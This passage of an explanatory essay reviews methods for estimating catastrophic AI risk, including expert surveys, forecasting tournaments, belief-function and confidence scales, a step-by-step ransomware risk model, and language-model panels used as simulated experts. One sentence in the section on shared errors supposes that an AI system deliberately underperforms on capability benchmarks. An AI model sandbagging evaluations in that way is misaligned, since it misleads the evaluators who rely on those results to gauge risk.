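It would, however, count in the panel's separate question about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' answers to that question imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi study's figures for its more serious risks. The two panels' estimates seem to differ much less when the financial thresholds match, although the threshold for deaths is far lower here.

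The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can pull well above the median. Saeri and colleagues present them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, using a much stricter definition of catastrophe.

The 24 risks also cannot be added together, because they overlap heavily. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. The study did not ask for the combined probability.

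Press reports have blurred these distinctions. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the Delphi study's 10% alongside an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, potentially within a decade. It described the Delphi figure as the chance that "AI systems could cause catastrophic harm", as if the experts had given a single estimate for AI as a whole.

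The study is more useful for comparing risks than for judging their absolute size. Experts also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. Even these comparisons are rough, because experts were not told which precautions "pragmatic" efforts would include and may have imagined different policies.

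### How the choice of respondents affects the estimate

Who is on a panel can matter as much as what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, they answered a question closely adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the earlier survey. The wording and the date differed slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

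AI Impacts tries to limit this kind of selection by inviting everyone who has published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

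A response rate of 10% leaves a lot of room for error. Of those who responded, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. If only 25% of those who did not respond would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. Respondents could also be less worried than those who did not respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

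Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions and to an earlier round's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the method's robustness, partly because earlier reports described it too briefly. A large, broadly recruited sample is better evidence of what researchers think than a handful of interviews, but even a higher response rate would not show whether the researchers are right.

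Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys but are even weaker evidence of what experts in general believe. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. A series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies included one estimate of about 50% and another of at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers acknowledge that they recruited through their own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

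### The accuracy record

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. Language models did much better than most forecasters expected on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

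| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, but their larger errors on climate technology help to explain why they had no overall advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters'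 median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Both groups outperformed educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. But the typical participant could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

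The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about these risks than the others.

### What past accuracy says about catastrophe

The four AI results are good evidence that forecasters, and superforecasters in particular, underestimated how quickly AI would improve. They are weaker evidence of poor calibration in general. If the four outcomes were independent, and each probability in the table were the chance of a result at least that good, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 attempts for a calibrated forecaster who gave the superforecasters' probabilities. But the results were closely related. A single unexpected advance in language models could have produced them all, so they are closer to one large surprise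 than to four separate ones.

Underestimating AI's abilities is also different from underestimating its danger. If a forecaster accepts the longitudinal panel's median risks of a catastrophe by 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and thinks slow progress is 90% likely and rapid progress 10% likely, the overall risk is 2.8%. If the benchmark results lead the forecaster to swap the probabilities of the two scenarios, the risk rises to 9.2%, a little over three times as much. The sceptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of 250. Misjudging the speed of progress can explain only a small part of that difference, and the rest depends on what very capable systems would do and how people would respond.

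Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle the matter soon either. If the concerned group's 25% were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of reaching 2031 without a catastrophe would be 97%. For the sceptics it would be almost 100%. Eight years without a catastrophe would therefore give hardly any reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

Accuracy in the tournament did not correlate with estimates of risk, and neither the superforecasters nor the specialists had a better record. An official therefore cannot cite tournament accuracy to defend the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3%. Some estimates may still be better than others. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to stand out from chance, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. The participants were also fairly skilled to begin with, which leaves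 less variation in accuracy to compare with anything else.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%. The results will better test forecasts made eight years ahead, but they won't directly test anyone's calibration on events that destroy much of humanity.

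### The objection that no method supports the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, think that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They made the argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued it in 2026, adding in a preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They argue that such numbers mainly "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

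Their argument begins with a government's duty to justify its decisions to the people it regulates. Someone who gives odds on a horse race need not explain them, because anyone can ignore them. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject its fears, so it has to justify the probability behind the decision. If a forecaster claimed an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

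Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to convince a sceptic of a risk estimate. The first is to count similar past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents. None of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

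The second way is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts using the laws of physics and past observations, but nobody has such a theory for a technology that interacts with companies, governments and armies. That leaves personal judgement, which can convince a sceptic only if the forecaster has shown some skill at similar questions. The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor here, since accuracy on the resolved questions did not show whose long-term estimates to trust.

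They object to forecasts of existential risk and to the use of such forecasts in public policy, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the longitudinal panel and considers it extremely valuable.

Philip Tetlock argues that events that look unique usually belong to a broader class. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to do so in 2015, but forecasters could still learn from failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and reply that extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede part of the point by treating predictions of other forecasters' views as a second-best standard.

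Officials' decisions about safeguards imply a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if the officials decline to look at numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, and a safeguard would reduce its probability by a tenth. The safeguard is worth buying for $10 billion if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, but for $500 billion only if it is above 5%. An official who rejects the safeguard at either price is acting as though the probability were below the threshold for that price.

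On the panel's medians for 2100, the cheaper safeguard passes easily whether progress is slow or rapid, but the expensive one passes only if progress is rapid. So the estimates may be good enough for some decisions and far too uncertain for others. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that if the numbers are guesses, it means little that they exceed 0.1%, just as a guess about aliens would not justify a modest programme of defence against them. A government therefore still has to explain why it finds the scenario credible before it uses the probability to help decide how much to spend.

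### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that a single probability hides too much, but proposes asking for more numbers rather than none. He gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From these, the person might estimate the chance of rolling a star as one in three. But the die could have anywhere from one to four sides with stars.

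In the mathematical theory that Lohn recommends, Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between them measures ignorance. The theory is a form of imprecise probability, a family of methods that describe uncertainty with a range or several numbers when a single number would suggest too much knowledge.

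An analyst can record an expert's view as three shares that add up to 100%: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The corresponding probability is C/(C + N), which ignores the share for ignorance. Lohn uses this to show that the sceptics and the concerned group could, in principle, agree about the evidence for catastrophe:

| Group | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
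|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this invented case, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the real participants for these shares, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest they also disagree about the evidence for one. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

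The extra questions take little time and would often be revealing. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while also saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Someone whose 10% came from a detailed study of possible accidents would give the same probability but describe very different evidence.

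The calculations for combining experts' answers are harder to recommend. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If an analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If the analyst treats them as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. This choice can therefore change the result tenfold. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, and the strange results they sometimes produce, are an important shortcoming.

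The 4.2% figure also depends on the experts' starting probabilities, as it did for the volcanologists with independent evidence. Ordinary probability theory gives 4.2% if both experts started at 50%, but 81% if both started at 1%. For catastrophes without precedent, experts may start with almost any probability.

Calibration is also harder to test with Belief and Plausibility. A long record can show that someone's 25% forecasts are miscalibrated, but a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% is compatible with almost any frequency. Lohn says the change is mainly meant to help people understand and communicate risk better, rather than to improve accuracy. That is a good reason to ask for the extra numbers alongside a probability, since the probability can still be checked against events.

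A range may be enough for many decisions. If an expert puts a risk between 0.5% and 8%, an official whose threshold for acting is 0.1% can act, and one whose threshold is 10% can decline to act. An official whose threshold is 5% learns that the expert's knowledge is not enough to decide.

### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have faced the same problem for longer and use a less mathematical solution. They state how likely something is and, separately, how good the basis for that judgement is.

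The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, gave its authors common guidance in 2010. They express likelihood in words with fixed meanings, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. They express confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. If a finding has a probability but no confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

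American intelligence agencies follow a similar practice under a 2015 directive, in which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. Analysts also explain how much they trust their sources and reasoning, often by calling their confidence high, moderate or low. Under the directive, they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the analysts think an attack is improbable, or that they think it is probable but have only weak evidence.

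A report that separates probability from confidence might summarize the panel's ninth wave in two statements. The first is that, if progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 10% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The second is that confidence in this estimate is low, because there are no past cases, the experts disagree widely, and nobody has tested their calibration on such events. Readers who see only one of the statements could mistake the 10% for something like an insurer's estimate, or wrongly infer from the low confidence that the risk is small.

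Confidence levels are vague unless the organisers define them. Organisers can make them more exact by asking experts how far their probability might move after another year of research. Suppose an expert says 5% and thinks the research would lead to either 1% or 20%. To be coherent, this expert must consider the higher figure about 21% likely, because 0.79 × 1% + 0.21 × 20% is about 5%. A colleague who also says 5%, but expects to stay between 4% and 6%, has a much firmer estimate. Only the first expert's estimate gives an official a reason to pay for the research before choosing an expensive policy.

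Separate scales for probability and confidence also give reluctant experts a way to answer. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it. An interviewer could let that third group give a wide range and mark their confidence as very low. Anyone who still declined would have some reason other than having to sound sure.

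However, the standard vocabularies are too coarse to describe the probability of catastrophes. The climate scale has one term for everything from 0% to 1%, and the intelligence scale goes no lower than 1%. The panel's median of 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress is too low for the intelligence scale, and on the climate scale it would have the same term as a probability of one in a million. For such risks, organisers should report the number and use words only to describe confidence.

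## Risk models built from expert and machine judgements

An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% has combined many smaller judgements without stating them, so a critic who finds the figure too high cannot tell which judgement to dispute. Nuclear engineers have long made such judgements explicit. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, divided a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities into an overall estimate.

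Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that this approach assumes engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is much harder for AI systems with general abilities. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but doesn't define the term, and specialists disagree on what would qualify.

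### A ransomware attack in ten parameters

One detailed proposal comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The modellers first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using crime statistics and past cases. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems of varying ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, a ransomware attack on a fairly small company.

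The attackers are a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million. They break in through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet, copy its files and encrypt the originals. They then demand a ransom for unlocking the files and keeping the copies secret. The company has 75 to 250 employees and reasonable basic security. Six of the ten parameters are probabilities, each of which assumes that the attack has succeeded so far:

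| Step | Probability of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining greater control of the system | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

The other four are the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Multiplying the first five probabilities gives an 11% chance that an attempt ends with encrypted files, and including the sixth gives a 3% chance that it ends in payment. Any further steps would lower both figures, but the researchers did not ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

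Small changes to the probabilities in such a chain compound quickly. If AI added 10 percentage points to each of the first five probabilities, the chance of encrypting the files would rise from 11% to 23%. The model also makes it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts who expect very different losses may find they agree about every technical step and differ only over how many new criminals AI would attract.

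The model simplifies attacks by assuming that each step either succeeds or fails and that one failure ends the attack, although a real attacker might find another way in. One specialist reviewed each set of starting figures and could have been swayed by seeing them already filled in. To test this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

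### From benchmark results to help for attackers

Nobody has data on attacks assisted by AI systems that don't exist yet, so the method uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five that ranged from easy to hard.

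For each parameter and task, they asked what the parameter's value would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve and the attackers had full access to the system. Such a system must succeed more than nine times out of ten at that task and at each easier one, and it should usually fail at harder ones. The answers link benchmark results to the risk model. When a new AI system appears, researchers can use its benchmark results to choose the relevant answers without questioning the experts again.

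Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist answered 50 four-step questions, covering ten parameters at five levels of ability. They answered the questions twice under the IDEA procedure, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between.

The experts' estimates of numbers and money varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and increasingly so as the tasks became harder. This may reflect real uncertainty about more capable AI, but probabilities also have less room to vary because they cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, perhaps having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

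The published report shows the ransomware totals only as charts, but an earlier study by the same group gives a sense of how much such estimates vary. Its two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI, given a 25% chance without it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared these panels with two panels of language models. The four panels' average estimates ranged from about 27% to 34% for an AI system that could solve only the easiest task, and from 38% to 82% for one that could solve the hardest. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

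Estimating risk from the benchmarks is difficult partly because they test only some of the skills an attacker needs. An AI system's ability to solve a cryptographic puzzle is weak evidence of whether it could persuade a frightened company to pay. Experts therefore have to guess what else a system with that level of technical skill could do.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across specialists. A low correlation may be a sign of overprecision, but a specialist with better evidence than everyone else could reasonably be both confident and far from the average.

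The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The model assumes that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI system, and it leaves out improvements in defence, so it may overstate the harm. It may also understate the harm, because experts find it hard to allow for rare, extremely costly attacks when they estimate an average.

### How shared errors affect the total

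Errors in different parameters partly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose each of the four main parameters is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25, because the combined error on a log scale grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

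An expert's errors are often in the same direction, since someone who overestimates AI's usefulness for writing malicious code will probably overestimate it elsewhere. To allow for this, each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws a value for every parameter from that expert's stated ranges. The results of thousands of runs show how far the total could vary.

Suppose one expert thinks AI would leave all four factors unchanged, and another thinks it would double each of them. If the simulation keeps each expert's answers together, it gives equal chances of no increase and a 16-fold increase, for an average multiplier of 8.5. If it picks an expert separately for each factor, a 16-fold increase occurs in only one run out of 16 on average, and the average multiplier is about 5. Mixing the answers would hide much of the disagreement and lower the estimate of expected harm.

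However, the simulation treats the errors within one expert's ranges as independent. An expert may be unsure whether success on benchmarks translates into success against real companies. If it doesn't, most of that expert's estimates will be too high, but the simulation will rarely draw low values for all of them together. An interviewer could reduce this problem by asking how likely benchmark skills are to carry over, and then asking for the other parameters twice, once assuming they do and once assuming they don't.

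Some factors also affect each other. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Suppose an attack is equally likely to have a 10% chance of success and 100 attackers or a 30% chance and 300 attackers. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is (10 + 90)/2, or 50. Multiplying the average chance, 20%, by the average number of attackers, 200, gives only 40.

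A flaw in the benchmark results would affect every parameter in all nine models, so agreement between the models would not reveal it. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or if the system deliberately performs badly, all the estimates of how much it helps attackers will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if modellers included it.

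### Biological risk and safeguards

A model can also be much simpler. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated its yearly probability as things stood, and then under conditions about AI and safeguards. The median specialist answered:

| Condition | Yearly probability |
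|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Language models match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same, with screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and stronger safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

On these medians, the AI capability would multiply the risk by five, and the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. These comparisons are useful to an official choosing between policies, even if the baseline is uncertain. But the specialists estimated the final outcome directly, so it is unclear whether they expected AI to bring in more attackers, raise each attacker's chance of success or make an epidemic deadlier.

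Most of the specialists expected language models to reach this level only after 2030. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. Taken at face value, their conditional forecasts would then imply a yearly risk of 1.5% without the safeguards.

That conclusion may be too quick. A specialist who learns that a model passed the test years early might decide that the test was easier than it looked, so passing it means less. Another might decide that they had underestimated AI in general, and raise their forecast above 1.5%. The organisers would need to ask them again to find out. Checking the forecasts against events would take far longer, because even at a yearly risk of 1.5% the next ten years would probably pass without such an epidemic.

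### Simulated experts

Questioning specialists about a single cyberattack model can take weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate AI's effect in all nine cyberattack models. They gave it five roles, including malware analyst and network defence specialist, and averaged the answers.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of numbers and amounts of money were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the harm were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the full simulation, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

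The results suggested that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine attacks and decreased it for the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the decrease came from the width of the ranges they gave.

For numbers and money, the simulation used a distribution with this mean:

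(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose that without AI, the harm from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $2 million, which gives a mean of about $483,000. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely harm would rise to $300,000, but gives a range of only $100,000 to $600,000. The mean falls to about $317,000, even though the estimated harm from a typical attack has gone up. An organiser can catch this by showing each respondent the mean their answers imply.

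Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more systematically. Their main panels used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with five expert roles each. Because the risks of interest have no observable true value, they began with a related question that does. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other results, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The third benchmark, CyberGym, tests whether AI systems can demonstrate 1,507 software flaws. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

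| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did much better than averaging the displayed results would have. Lorenz and Fritz also checked the panels' calibration by grouping similar estimates and comparing them with the actual success rates, and found an average gap of 1.6 to 4.1 points. But the ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers had not asked for a particular confidence level, so these figures don't measure overprecision exactly, but ranges like these are too narrow to treat as 90% ranges.

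Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems had taken the tests. With the names of the systems and the benchmark hidden, the correlation between estimated and actual results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels could evidently use what they knew about each system's strength to rank it against the others. On CyberGym, the calibration gap was largest when the missing system was better than every system shown. This case, in which the panels had no stronger system for comparison, most resembles forecasting the effects of future AI.

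The researchers then put questions from three human studies to the simulated panels. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5 points on average, which was less than the two human panels differed from each other. On the ransomware model, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the numbers of attackers and attempts. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' medians for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

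The panels agreed most closely when AI was assumed to be weak or the date was near, partly because all respondents in the cyber studies, human and simulated, had seen the same figures for a world without AI. Anyone who repeated those figures would also have agreed closely with the experts about the least capable AI. The answers for very capable AI are a better test, and the panels diverged on those.

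### A misread question and a panel of one

One disagreement over the ransomware model shows how a simulated panel can fail unnoticed. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. When asked how AI would change the payment, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The model already applies the 30% in a separate step, so starting from $165,000 would have counted the chance of payment twice and made expected ransom income 70% too low.

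Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the simulated experts' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human medians. Being able to rerun a question is an advantage over a human panel, which an organiser can seldom reconvene to fix one ambiguous sentence. But without human answers to compare with, eight of the ten simulated experts would have appeared to agree on a sensible starting point. Organisers who use simulated panels should therefore put at least a few of the same questions to people.

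Giving one language model several roles adds little independent judgement. On the ransomware questions, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The final agreement within a panel was therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer was. Using several models is better than inventing more roles, although models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

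### Calibration on resolved questions and beyond

A language model nearly always gives a number if the instructions demand one, as they did in these studies, so the number doesn't show that the model has any relevant knowledge. A refusal is equally hard to interpret, since the developer may have trained the model to avoid subjects such as pathogens. As with a human expert, the organiser should record the model's probability separately from its willingness to answer.

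Questions with known outcomes can test whether those probabilities are calibrated. Research from 2024, cited by Lorenz and Fritz, found that language models approached the accuracy of human crowds when they could search for information or when researchers combined several models. In the later experiment by Bosse and colleagues, splitting questions improved a language model's calibration. These results are encouraging for forecasts of ordinary news events within a few months.

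They do not establish that models have reached parity with superforecasters. A comparison with too few questions can miss a real difference. Suppose the gap between a model's Brier score and a superforecaster's has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With 200 unrelated questions, the average gap has a margin of error of about 0.02, so a model that is worse by that much could easily look equal. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take almost 900 questions, and more if many of them depend on the same events.

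Even true equality on such questions might not extend to rare events, because the Brier score barely penalises errors in tiny probabilities. A model that answered 1% whenever the right answer was 1 in 10,000 could look very well calibrated while overstating every rare risk a hundredfold. Organisers can check for this error by asking about events whose small probabilities are known from long records, such as particular kinds of accident, but good answers there would not prove that the model can judge an unprecedented catastrophe.

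Conditional forecasts about attacks, whether from models or people, are also hard to score. Murray and colleagues propose forecasting the results of controlled experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. These experiments can test some steps of a risk model within months, but they can't test how real criminals behave.

### Models that repeat human estimates

Language models are trained on text from the internet, where the best-known estimates of catastrophic risk are widely repeated. If a model outputs a 10% chance of extinction from AI, that figure may be based on the arguments, or it may be copied from the median of a survey of researchers. If it is copied, its agreement with the survey adds no evidence for the estimate.

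Copying can also distort a combined forecast. Suppose one group of experts gives a risk of 10% and an independent group gives 2%, for an average of 6%. If an organiser adds a language model that has learned the first group's answer and repeats it, the average rises to 7.3% without any new evidence.

Copying can inflate a model's accuracy record too. A model that can look up a prediction market's current price or a superforecaster's published probability can match their scores by repeating those numbers. It may still be useful to someone who wants a quick answer, but its score doesn't show how well it would do on a question that no person has forecast.

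Lorenz and Fritz chose two cyber studies published after their main models' training data ended, which reduced the risk that the models had already seen them. The ice-sheet study dates from 2019, and they accept that the models may have seen it. Choosing studies published after the training data ends does not help if a model can search the web, so organisers also need to block access to existing forecasts.

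An organiser can also test whether the model's answer depends on the human estimates it is shown. They could ask the same question in three separate sessions: one with no human estimate, one with a report that experts say 1%, and one with a report that they say 20%. If the answer follows the reported figure and the reasons barely change, the model is deferring to the experts, and the organiser should not count it as another member of the panel.
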